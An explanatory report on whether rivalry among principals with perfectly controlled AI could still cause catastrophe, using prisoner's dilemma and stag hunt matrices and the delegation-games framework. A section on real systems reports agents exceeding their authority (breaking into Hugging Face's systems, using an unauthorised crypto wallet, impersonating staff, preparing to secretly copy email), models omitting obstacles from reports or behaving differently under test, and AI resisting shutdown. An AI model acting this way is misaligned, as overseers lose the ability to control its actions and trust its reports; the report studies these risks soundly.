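# Could competition cause an AI catastrophe if alignment were solved?

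## The question, and the game theory it needs

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI to do what someone wants. Most writing on AI catastrophe starts from a failure to solve this problem, in which a machine more capable than its makers pursues its own aims and nobody can stop it. A smaller body of work covers what could still go wrong if engineers solved it. If every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, could rivalry among the owners still end in catastrophe?

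Suppose two rival states each have nuclear missiles on submarines that the other cannot find. Neither dares to attack first, because enough of the victim's submarines would survive to destroy the attacker. Each state then uses an AI system that flawlessly tracks the other's submarines. Neither government wants a war, but each now fears losing its submarines at the start of one, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first and knows that its rival does too. Both AI systems did what they were told, yet both states would have been safer if neither had used its system. The mechanism comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, who add that its plausibility remains to be seen.

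The thought experiment generalises this case. It assumes perfect control, meaning that each AI system competently does what its own principal wants, though writers hold several versions of this assumption. A principal is the state, firm or person on whose behalf an AI system acts. Deployment means putting a system to use in an economy, a government or an armed force, as distinct from building it. Catastrophe means human extinction, mass death on a global scale, or a permanent loss of most people's influence over their future. Assuming perfect control removes one cause of catastrophe so that the others can be studied alone, and it does not require believing that perfect control is realistic. If catastrophe is still possible under perfect control, solving alignment is not enough to prevent it. How likely catastrophe would be is a separate and harder question.

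### Where the question comes from

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) distinguished the control problem, how to build AI that carries out its designers' intentions, from the political problem, how to get the people and institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good. The thought experiment assumes a full solution to the control problem and examines what remains. Bostrom's main worry about competition, however, involved the control problem. He feared that developers racing to be first would accept more risk to humanity's survival for the sake of speed, and in such a race a badly built AI can still cause the harm.

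Two years later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that analysts were sorting the dangers of AI into only two categories, misuse and accidents. Misuse is unethical use, such as faking a video to disrupt politics. Accidents involve unintended behaviour, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on a culprit or a faulty machine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure, meaning the environment and incentives that a technology creates for decision-makers. Their example is the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped cause it because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the trains worked as designed, and the argument does not require that anybody misused them.

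A danger is structural if changing any one party's conduct would leave the level of risk roughly the same. By contrast, much of the risk of misuse or accident goes away if the malicious user is restrained or the careless engineer is trained. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

Incentives also influence how AI is designed. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

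*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, gives a current version of the scheme. It divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. Perfect control would remove misalignment and, since it assumes competence, most mistakes. That leaves misuse and structural risks. The paper defines misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent, which hardly describes a government that attacks its neighbour with an AI it built itself. It leaves structural risks out of scope on the ground that they often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

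These headings overlap. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and partly a product of incentives. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, remarked that "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. But a government that deploys a dangerous system because its rival might do so can still be reckless. Structural risk is best defined as danger that comes from the situation actors are in, rather than from one actor's malice or one system's malfunction. This definition leaves open who deserves blame.

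*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classifies cases in which people delegate tasks to AI systems by the number of human stakeholders and then the number of systems: single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi. An institution counts as one stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Most technical safety research up to then had concerned the single/single case. Critch and Krueger doubted that the world would remain single/single, a view they call the multiplicity thesis. Once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in it, its creators may disagree over how to use it, its owners can make money by selling copies, and other laboratories will try to reproduce it. In the paper's terms, perfect control would solve single/single delegation for every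 pair of stakeholder and AI system, but the world would still be multi/multi.

Critch and Krueger present evidence on both sides of whether such a solution would suffice, and don't choose between them. Their hopeful example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments agreed to 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their opposing example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms together caused the stock market to plunge. Both analogies are limited, because no signatory of the Protocol had to fear that a rival would conquer it by cheating, and the stock market recovered from the crash.

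*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. In some of them, automated companies trade with one another ever faster until people can no longer stop them. In another, two countries' systems for detecting an attack set off a war. These stories are evidence about competition and disobedience together, because the companies come to pursue objectives that their own boards don't understand, and the war begins with a malfunction.

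Seth Herd asks the question bluntly in the title of a forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He worries that obedient AI would spread until somebody used it to attack first. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems do what humans want, and then asks what dangers are left. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. If they are right, solving alignment could make some of the remaining dangers worse.

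### How rational players reach an outcome that all of them dislike

Game theory studies situations in which each party's outcome depends on the choices of all the parties. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* allows for outcomes that none of the parties intended, so the theory suits this question.

The players in this game are the two states, A and B, and each chooses between restraint and deployment. Payoffs are numbers that rank the possible results for each player, with higher numbers for results the player prefers, all things considered. A state's payoffs already include any concern it has for its neighbour's safety, so nothing below requires states to be selfish. In each cell of the matrix, A's payoff comes first.

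Matrix 1: a prisoner's dilemma

| | B restrains itself | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A deploys | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from deployment. If B deploys, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from deployment. A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff for that player, given what the other player does, so A's best response is to deploy whatever B does. The game is symmetrical, so the same holds for B. Both deploy, and each gets 1.

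That result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off, because each state would get 3. Brilliant's *Game Theory*, a page of an online mathematics course, describes this gap between the game's only equilibrium and its efficient outcome as the heart of the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment on the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which, according to Wikipedia's *Game theory*, pursued such studies because they might apply to nuclear strategy.

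Two governments that both deploy can reach the better cell, where both show restraint, only if both change course, and each controls only its own choice. If A alone returns to restraint, its payoff falls from 1 to 0. Foresight doesn't help, because even if A understands the whole matrix and knows that B does too, deploying still gives A 1 more whatever B does. A promise alone doesn't help either, because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. A penalty of more than 1 on whoever deploys would make restraint each government's best response whatever the other does, but somebody has to be able to impose it, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that states have no overarching authority to do so.

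The numbers are arbitrary. Any game has the same result if each player ranks the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: deploying alone, joint restraint, joint deployment, and restraining itself alone. Amodei fears that AI companies could end up in such a game over the filters that stop their models from helping to make biological weapons. In some of Anthropic's models, the filters account for close to 5% of the total cost of running the model, and a company that removes its filters saves that money.

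The stag hunt is a less hopeless game. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters set out after a stag and lose track of each other. Neither can catch the stag alone, but either can catch a hare. Each would rather share the stag than have a hare to herself, but a hunter who keeps after the stag while her partner chases a hare gets nothing. Lowering the payoff of deploying alone from 4 to 2 turns Matrix 1 into a stag hunt.

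Matrix 2: a stag hunt

| | B restrains itself | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A deploys | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best response is now to match B. If B restrains itself, A gets 3 from restraint and 2 from deploying. If B deploys, A gets 1 from deploying and 0 from restraint. There are two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual deployment, and both states prefer mutual restraint.

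To reach mutual restraint, each state needs enough confidence that the other will restrain itself. Suppose A thinks B will do so with probability *p*. Restraint then gives A an average payoff of 3*p*, and deployment gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so restraint is better only when *p* is above one half. If the payoff for restraining alone is −8 instead of 0, the threshold rises to nine tenths. A state could then deploy because it is only 80% sure of its rival's restraint, even though both prefer mutual restraint. In Matrix 1, no degree of confidence would be enough, because deployment's average payoff is higher by exactly 1 at every value of *p*.

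Which game rival states or firms actually play is an empirical question that depends on how much a lead is worth and how badly a laggard suffers. Herd describes his scenario as a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, so nobody can punish a defector later. Different payoffs can remove the problem. If the payoff for restraint against a deploying rival were 2 in Matrix 2, restraint would be the best response whatever the rival did.

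### Four proposed routes to catastrophe

Two states can land in the worse cell of a matrix without anything that deserves the name of catastrophe. Writers have proposed four ways in which competition among principals with obedient AI might go that far:

1. War: AI gives the states that command it reasons or opportunities to attack that they would otherwise lack.
2. Proliferation: so many principals come to hold destructive AI that sooner or later one of them uses it.
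3. Seizure of power: one principal gains a large enough lead to overpower its rivals, or its own fellow citizens, for good.
4. Gradual loss of influence: firms and governments hand more and more work and decisions to obedient machines in order to keep up with one another, until most people have no say in what happens.

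## What perfect control assumes

How many of these four routes remain possible depends on what perfect control includes. An obedient AI can start a war by accident if it misreads a radar signal, while an AI that puts humanity's interests above its government's orders may refuse to start one. People who suppose that "alignment is solved" often leave such details unstated. The five that matter are whom the AI obeys, how competent it is, whether control makes it slower or weaker, whether every actor has such control, and whether rivals can check this.

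### Five details

The principal of a commercial chatbot could be the user who types a request, the company that trained the model, or the state that can give the company orders. If a user asks for help with a weapon and the model refuses as its training intended, the developer, not the user, has control. Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, raises further questions, such as who takes over when the principal dies, whose orders count when members of a group disagree, and how the AI recognises an impostor. Perfect control assumes that these questions have answers, and that each system has one identifiable principal, which may be an institution, and cannot be commanded by anyone else. This rules out theft and jailbreaking (wording a request so that a model ignores its restrictions).

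Perfect control assumes that an AI is competent as well as obedient, because otherwise its mistakes could cause a catastrophe that is wrongly attributed to competition. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, which is now called intent alignment. This definition covers only motive, so an AI that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its operator likes them is still aligned, and so is one that builds a disobedient successor by mistake. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) also required competence, seeking an agent that understands its user's intentions and robustly achieves them.

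A competent AI makes good use of the information it has, but competence can't mean knowing everything. If every AI knew every rival's plans, no state would have to guess whether its neighbour meant to attack. Competence also doesn't guarantee that systems with different principals will reach an agreement. In the discussion under his stories about automated companies, Critch said that an AI closely aligned with its own board would not automatically succeed at bargaining with other companies.

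Researchers call any loss of speed or capability that comes with control an alignment tax. It is a strong assumption that this tax is zero. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Herd compares a well-behaved AI to an employee who repeats the boss's instructions back before starting and consults her before committing the company to a plan. A competitor whose system skips these steps acts sooner. The tax is zero only if the AI knows what its principal wants without often having to ask. Some writers doubt that control can be separated from competitive pressure.

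Perfect control also assumes that everyone with powerful AI uses the alignment solution. Publishing the solution doesn't guarantee this, and if one careless laboratory leaves it out, the danger of an AI with its own aims returns.

The basic version of perfect control assumes no verification. In the stag hunt, state A restrains itself only if it is confident enough that B will do the same. Learning that B's AI obeys B adds little to that confidence, since an obedient AI attacks when B tells it to. A also needs to know what B's orders are and whether B might later change them. Even checking obedience takes unusual access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the outside evaluators whom OpenAI admitted in November 2026 may see unfinished versions of its models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may question its staff. Rival states do not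 normally give each other this kind of access.

In that basic version, every powerful AI system competently does what its one principal wants, without being slower or less capable as a result, and rivals cannot check what orders it has been given. Changing any of these assumptions changes which dangers remain.

| Version | Dangers it removes | Dangers it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment only: the AI tries to do what its principal wants, but may blunder | AI with aims of its own | Accidents, harmful orders, rivalry between principals |
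| Perfect control, basic version | AI with aims of its own, and accidents due to its incompetence | Harmful orders, and rivalry between principals who cannot check on each other |
| Costly control: obedient AI is slower or weaker | The same, for principals who accept the cost | Those of the basic version, and pressure to deploy AI without control |
| Partial control: only some actors have it | The same, for those actors' own systems | Those of the basic version, uncontrolled AI elsewhere, and unequal power |
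| Verified control: rivals can check each other's AI and its orders | Those of the basic version, and mistaken fears about a rival's present orders | Harmful orders, real conflicts of interest, and orders that change later |
| Alignment to humanity: competent AI serves people in general, even against its principal | AI with aims of its own, harmful orders, and much of the conflict between principals | Disputes about what serves people, and developers' reluctance to build it |

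Arguments that reach catastrophe even under verified control are the most informative about competition, because those that work only if control is costly or partial are still partly about unsolved alignment.

### Obedience to one principal or service to everyone

An AI with intent alignment would shut down a neighbouring country's power grid if its government ordered it to, but an AI aligned to humanity would refuse if the attack would harm people in general. If every AI were aligned to humanity, the systems of two hostile states would share an aim, and neither government could use its own against the other's population. That would assume away much of the conflict, so the thought experiment has to assume that different AIs obey different principals.

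Whether perfect control counts as alignment depends on the definition. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper on competing uses of the term, distinguishes three ideals. Under task reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what its developers or users want. Under social judiciousness, it is misaligned if its use creates or worsens undesirable trends in society, as when a video recommender maximises clicks as its designers wished and leaves viewers addicted. Under takeover avoidance, which comes from worries about AI that outgrows human control, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Perfect control guarantees task reliability but not social judiciousness. It does not guarantee takeover avoidance as the paper words it either, because an AI that carries out a coup for whoever controls it is optimising for an undesirable effect. So two people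 who disagree about whether alignment would prevent a coup may only be using different definitions.

People disagree about whether an AI could be aligned to humanity. In the discussion under Herd's *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, one commenter argued that large groups want incompatible things, so an AI can serve only one person or a very small group. Another replied that an acceptable political compromise would be enough, one that leaves people free to pursue happiness in their own way as long as they respect others' rights. Simply averaging everyone's values would not work, since some people want to hurt others. Herd suggested aligning AI to the overlap among people's values, roughly the wish to do as one likes without interference. Under either proposal, the AI would not have to satisfy everyone completely, but someone would still have to write the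 compromise, and rival states would have reason to fight over who does.

The forum post *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* proposes aligning AI to democratically determined values instead. It claims that intent-aligned AI poses a far higher risk to humanity than AI aligned to society, and that solving intent alignment first could raise the risk. The first claim is plausible, since an AI aligned to society would refuse a harmful order that an intent-aligned AI would follow. The second also requires that people would use obedient AI more widely or more dangerously than AI they could not trust to obey.

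### Why developers might choose obedience

Herd expects the first AI systems as capable as people to take orders. One reason, he writes in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, is that people in charge of AI projects like power and naturally prefer their own values to the aggregate of everybody's. In a comment under his 2024 essay, he notes that profit is another reason. Companies also already train their models to follow instructions, so they wouldn't have to change course to build obedient systems.

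Herd thinks obedience is also the safer choice. Nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough to entrust the future to a machine that acts on them, and such a machine might resist correction if its makers got the values slightly wrong. People can order an obedient AI to stop, to explain its plans honestly, or to help find faults in its own design. Herd hopes they could use such orders to turn rough obedience into something better as the AI grew more capable, provided its capabilities grew slowly.

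It is hard to make an AI stop on command, because an AI that aims to complete its last instruction has a reason to resist shutdown. It can't complete anything once it is switched off. In the 2025 essay, Herd suggests a ranked list of standing orders: shut down if told to, stay open to new instructions, and only then carry out the current one. He admits that this feels like a clumsy hack.

A commenter there doubted that obedience would be enough for developers. Companies already have to train models to refuse harmful requests, but these refusals are crude and users can get around them. To judge a complicated request, an AI would have to weigh the harm to other people, so it would need to understand human values and be disposed to apply them. Herd conceded that developers might try a mixture of obedience and values, and that the values could come to dominate, by accident or on purpose. His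 forecast rests on incentives, and companies that sell to the public also have an incentive not to sell AIs that help users commit crimes. The forecast seems more likely to hold for armed forces, which would have little use for a weapon that might refuse orders.

### Hard cases

Another commenter asked Herd what would happen if somebody told an obedient superintelligence to act on its own and do the right thing. He answered that the difficulty is how it would understand "the right thing", and that obedience could grow into alignment with human values if developers got it right enough. A perfectly controlled AI would interpret the phrase as its principal meant it. Two hostile governments could give the same order and get opposing military campaigns, each following its own government's idea of justice. The order produces alignment to humanity only if the principal wants an AI that will serve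 humanity even against the principal's own later wishes. A principal who gives the order with that intent gives up control, because the AI no longer answers to anyone.

The case raises a doubt about what it means to want something. People do not have one consistent set of values, which complicates a suggestion made by one participant in the same discussion that perfect obedience amounts to sharing the principal's values, since the AI must grasp what the principal really means. The behaviour of a smoker who keeps failing to quit can be read as wanting to smoke or as wanting to stop. An AI told to fetch coffee might rearrange its principal's life so that she sleeps better and no longer wants any. In the discussion under *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, Herd said that he uses "intent alignment" more narrowly than its original definition, to mean roughly following instructions as their giver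 intended them in the short term. For the thought experiment, a workable test is whether the principal would confirm the order after hearing an honest account of what the AI is about to do. The account has to be honest because an AI could otherwise pass the test by talking its principal into wanting something easier.

Critch imagines a board that tells its automated chief executive to stop consulting it because consultation slows the company down. He was unsure whether to call the result aligned. By the test of confirmation, control is intact if the AI keeps making the choices the board would have confirmed given what competitors are doing, and the board's regret is then about the competition. If the AI's choices drift away from what the board would have confirmed, control has weakened even though the AI obeyed the order.

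An AI that foresees a disaster, warns its principal and is overruled can still be doing what its principal wants, even though nobody wants a disaster. The principal may disbelieve the warning, or it may accept a one-in-ten risk of war because it thinks waiting is more dangerous. In the prisoner's dilemma, state A knows that joint deployment is worse than joint restraint and deploys anyway. Perfect control therefore requires the AI to give the warning and then obey. If the definition required the AI to refuse whenever it judged its principal's deeper interests to be at stake, AIs could veto governments' decisions, and the thought experiment would no longer be about obedience.

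### Whether control comes in degrees

So far this report has treated control over an AI as either complete or absent. Critch objects to this usage. When Christiano asked why the companies in his stories would maximise production if their AI systems were aligned with shareholders, Critch replied that he uses "alignment" to mean a quantity. He expects researchers to find ways to increase it but not to guarantee perfection, and he thinks it is unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as exactly 1. For example, 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is almost 0, whereas 1 raised to any power is 1.

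Suppose an AI departs from its principal's wishes in one action out of 10,000, at random. Over a million actions, the principal should expect about 100 departures, and the probability of none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The probability of no departures falls below one half after about 6,900 actions.

How alarming these departures are depends on whether anyone can catch and repair them. Herd considers even one failure in a thousand far too many for safety, but adds that an AI built to monitor its own work might tolerate more faults. With Critch's number, a check that caught 99% of departures would miss an average of one per million actions, with a 37% chance of missing none in a given million. The check would help this much only if it did not fail in the same situations as the AI.

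Critch also considered the reply that a system close enough to perfect alignment would correct itself the rest of the way. Herd expects something similar, since a roughly obedient AI can help people find its remaining faults. Critch doubted that the range of systems close enough to do this is wide, or that anyone could define it without considering what other parties demand when bargaining.

The formal claim that perfect control does not guarantee good outcomes has to assume control without any faults, because a sceptic could blame a bad outcome on any fault that remained. Arguments about a gradual loss of human influence need nearly perfect control, because small departures from it, over millions of decisions, could produce the same drift that these arguments attribute to competition. War, proliferation and seizure of power can happen with far less reliable control, since an army that carries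 out 9,999 of every 10,000 orders can still conquer a neighbour.

### How far real systems fall short

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test, and did not detect suspicious activity internally until 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

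*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was also introducing a new process for raising safety issues internally. By mid-October, OpenAI's public list had reached 19 incidents, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had found or published them months later. In one, an agent used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it to make a purchase, after reasoning about whether it had permission. In a lawsuit against OpenAI that ITPro covered in November, California alleges that 80 incidents showed a loss of control.

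Some agents went wrong by taking an instruction too far. Interia's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) describes tests in which the firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents tried to get into the systems of an outside research organisation and impersonated its staff. They were arguably obeying the words of the order, but the firm halted its tests, which suggests it would not have approved what they did.

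Measures meant to strengthen control may also have side effects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had prepared to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never did so. Hindustan Times reports that the company suspected this was caused by training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

None of these counts gives a failure rate like the one in Critch's comparison, because calculating a rate would also require the number of actions that agents completed without trouble. Many of the incidents happened in tests, some of which put agents under unusual pressure. The incidents show that developers sometimes fail to keep agents within their authority and can take months to notice.

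Newer models have not clearly narrowed the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's own assessment of two models from November 2026. The models scored much like their predecessor on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A principal who isn't told about the obstacles can't make an informed decision about whether to confirm an order.

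Test scores are uncertain evidence. OpenAI said on 3 December that it wants to know how its models will behave in far more situations than it can ever test (RBC-Ukraine, *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, 2026). More capable models also sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. A company could therefore build a perfectly obedient AI and still be unable to prove by testing, even to itself, that the AI is obedient.

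## A proof that perfect control does not guarantee good outcomes

Even if developers fixed all these faults and every AI system carried out its principal's wishes perfectly, the principals could still lose almost everything they stood to gain. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proves this using a prisoner's dilemma with carefully chosen payoffs. The paper's larger contribution is a way to separate losses caused by poor control from losses caused by poor cooperation.

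### Delegation games

In a delegation game, each principal hands all its decisions to one AI agent, and the agents then play a game against one another. Every combination of the agents' choices has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals, because an agent's goals may differ from its principal's.

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars, each with one passenger, can take either the motorway or a road along the beach. By the cars' own payoffs, the motorway is worth 6 and the beach road 2, less a congestion penalty of 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road if both cars choose the same route. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it. The first passenger, however, prefers the beach. There is a failure of control, because the passengers' payoffs add up to 5 when both cars take the motorway and would add up to 10 if the first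 car took the beach road instead. There is also a failure of cooperation, because the cars' own payoffs add up to 6 and would add up to 8 if they took different roads.

Control and cooperation each depend on what the agents want and on how good they are at getting it. Sourbut and colleagues therefore define four measures, each with a perfect score of 1.

- Individual alignment (IA) is the similarity between an agent's preferences and its principal's. Doubling every payoff, or adding 10 to each, leaves a player's preferences unchanged, so the two sets of payoffs first need rescaling to a common centre and size. IA is 1 minus half the distance between the rescaled payoffs. Opposite preferences score 0. The first car scores 1/3 and the second 5/6.
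- Individual capability (IC) is an agent's skill at pursuing its own preferences, given what the others do. It equals 1 − ε, where ε is the share of the gap between the agent's worst and best available responses that it fails to capture. An agent that could get anything from 0 to 10 and gets 9 has an IC of 0.9.
- Collective alignment (CA) is the similarity of the agents' preferences to one another. The measure compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's total payoff. CA is 1 minus the average distance from that imaginary agent, with more weight on agents whose preferences are stronger. It equals 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences. The two cars score 1/3.
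- Collective capability (CC) is the agents' skill at avoiding the losses that come from each pursuing its own interest. Let W be the highest average payoff that the agents could achieve, and w(0) the average payoff in their worst Nash equilibrium. Agents that make no individual mistakes and have a CC of δ secure at least w(0) + δ(W − w(0)). At 0 they may do no better than the worst equilibrium, and at 1 they reach the best outcome.

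Perfect control means that IA and IC both equal 1 for every agent. It places no condition on the two collective measures.

The fourth measure adapts the price of anarchy, an older measure equal to the best achievable average payoff divided by the average payoff in the worst equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced it in 1999, according to *Efficiency of equilibria in games with random payoffs* (Quattropani and Scarsini, 2020). The price of anarchy is 3 in both the prisoner's dilemma of Matrix 1 and the stag hunt of Matrix 2, because joint restraint gives each player a payoff of 3 and joint deployment gives each a payoff of 1. A related ratio, the price of stability, uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. It is still 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium, but 1 in the stag hunt, where joint restraint is also an equilibrium.

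The important measure for the principals is their welfare regret, the gap between the best total outcome they could have had and the one they got. Sourbut and colleagues use averages instead of totals, which doesn't affect the comparison. To compare games with different units, they divide the regret by the range from the worst welfare to the ideal. Ideal welfare is what the principals would have if each got its favourite outcome at the same time. This may be impossible, as with the two cars, which can't both have the motorway to themselves.

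### Almost everything lost under perfect control

The paper's Lemma 2 states that the regret can be arbitrarily close to the full width of this range, even with perfect control and only one equilibrium. This can happen with just two principals who have two choices each. The example below uses hypothetical numbers.

Matrix 3: a prisoner's dilemma with a small temptation

| | B restrains itself | B deploys |
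|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 1, 1 | 0, 1.01 |
| A deploys | 1.01, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Perfect alignment gives each agent the same preferences as its principal, so the agents play the game in the matrix. Perfect capability means each agent chooses its best response. As in Matrix 1, the best response is to deploy regardless of what the other agent does, though here deploying gains only 0.01. So both deploy, and each principal gets 0.01.

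Each principal would have had 1 under joint restraint, so the average regret is 0.99. Each principal's favourite outcome is worth 1.01 and its worst 0, so the regret is 0.99/1.01, or 98% of the range from worst to ideal welfare. If *d* stands for the 0.01 in the matrix, the share lost is (1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*), which is 99.8% at *d* = 0.001 and approaches 1 as *d* shrinks. In Matrix 1, by comparison, the principals lose half the range.

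These principals would do better with less reliable agents. If each agent independently restrained itself by mistake one time in ten, the principals' average payoff would rise from 0.01 to about 0.11, because the mistakes would sometimes produce restraint that neither principal would order. Mistakes can also do great harm. Lemma 5 of the paper describes games whose only equilibrium gives everyone the ideal outcome, but in which agents with small faults can settle close to the worst one.

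A penalty for deploying would solve the problem here, as it would in Matrix 1, and it would need to be only slightly more than 0.01. As *d* shrinks, the loss grows and the necessary penalty falls, so the cases with the largest losses are the easiest to fix if somebody can impose the penalty.

Games with very poor equilibria are easy to construct. *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* (2024) gives an example with two players who have three choices each. Both could get a payoff of 100, but in the two equilibria they get 1 and 2, or 3 and 1. The better equilibrium achieves 2% of the best average payoff. The paper looks for slight changes to such games that would improve the result.

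### Rivals who want nearly the same thing

In Matrix 3, each principal's favourite outcome is the other's worst. Lemma 4 shows that the loss can persist even when this conflict of interest almost disappears. The proof uses a game called the traveller's dilemma.

In a common version, an airline has lost two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each traveller separately to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays them. Otherwise, the traveller with the lower claim gets that amount plus 2 dollars, and the other gets that same amount minus 2 dollars. If both claim 100, each gets 100 dollars. But if one claims 100, the other can get 101 by claiming 99. The first then does better by claiming 98, and the same reasoning continues down to 2. In the only equilibrium, both claim 2 dollars and get 2 dollars.

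The travellers' payoffs never differ by more than 4 dollars, so they mostly prefer the same outcomes. Yet they lose 98 dollars each, or 97% of the range from 0 to 101. Sourbut and colleagues prove that as the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the regret approaches the entire range, even though control remains perfect. Two governments that agreed about almost everything could similarly give up their restraint in small steps, each one worth taking if the other government stood still.

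Even identical preferences do not guarantee a good outcome. Two allies can both prefer a new communications standard but keep using the old one because they need to use the same standard, much as players of a stag hunt can settle on mutual deployment.

### What full cooperation adds

By part of the paper's Proposition 3, if the agents have perfect collective capability as well as perfect control, the result is Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning that none of them could do better without another doing worse. This rules out joint deployment in Matrix 3, since both principals prefer joint restraint.

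The principals' total welfare may still fall short of its maximum. Suppose two states' agents must choose between two treaties. The first gives state A 10 points and state B 4, for a total of 14. The second gives A 4 and B 6, for a total of 10. Suppose also that A's agent counts each of A's points as a fifth of a point. It still ranks the treaties exactly as A does, so it is perfectly aligned with A. But the sum of the agents' scores is 2 + 4 = 6 under the first treaty and 0.8 + 6 = 6.8 under the second. Agents that maximise this sum choose the second treaty, which gives the states 4 fewer points in total.

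Proposition 3 guarantees the highest total welfare only if every agent scales its principal's payoffs by the same factor. These factors could come from the principals' instructions or from the rates at which they exchange goods, and Sourbut and colleagues stress that neither has to be fair. A Pareto-optimal bargain between a strong state and a weak one may leave the weak one with very little.

Theorem 1 puts these sources of loss together in an upper limit on the principals' regret:

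regret ≤ M + *r* × [(w(0) − w(ε)) + (1 − CC) × (W − w(0))] + R

M comes from agents that want something different from their principals, and it is 0 when individual alignment is perfect. The difference w(0) − w(ε) comes from individual mistakes, where w(ε) is the worst average payoff that agents making those mistakes could settle on. The next term is the loss from poor cooperation. The factor *r* converts the agents' units into the principals', and R is a remainder that accounts for unequal weights like those in the treaty example. R is 0 if the weights are equal or if all the agents have the same preferences.

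Perfect control removes M and the loss from mistakes. If each agent's payoffs also equal its principal's, only (1 − CC) × (W − w(0)) remains. In Matrix 3, W is 1 and w(0) is 0.01, so with no collective capability (CC = 0) the limit is 0.99, which equals the regret calculated above.

Raising collective capability to 0.5 guarantees the two principals an average payoff of at least 0.505. They also average 0.505 when one deploys alone and gets 1.01 while the other gets 0, so a guaranteed average does not rule out one side taking everything.

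Collective capability also doesn't show how the agents came to cooperate, whether through commitments, communication, norms or institutions. Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving all four problems is sufficient for good outcomes, but this is partly true by definition, since a high score for collective capability means that the agents avoided most of the loss.

### Simulated games

Sourbut and colleagues also tested how each measure affects welfare in randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 games with about ten possible outcomes each, found the outcomes that agents with those capabilities could produce, and averaged the principals' welfare over them.

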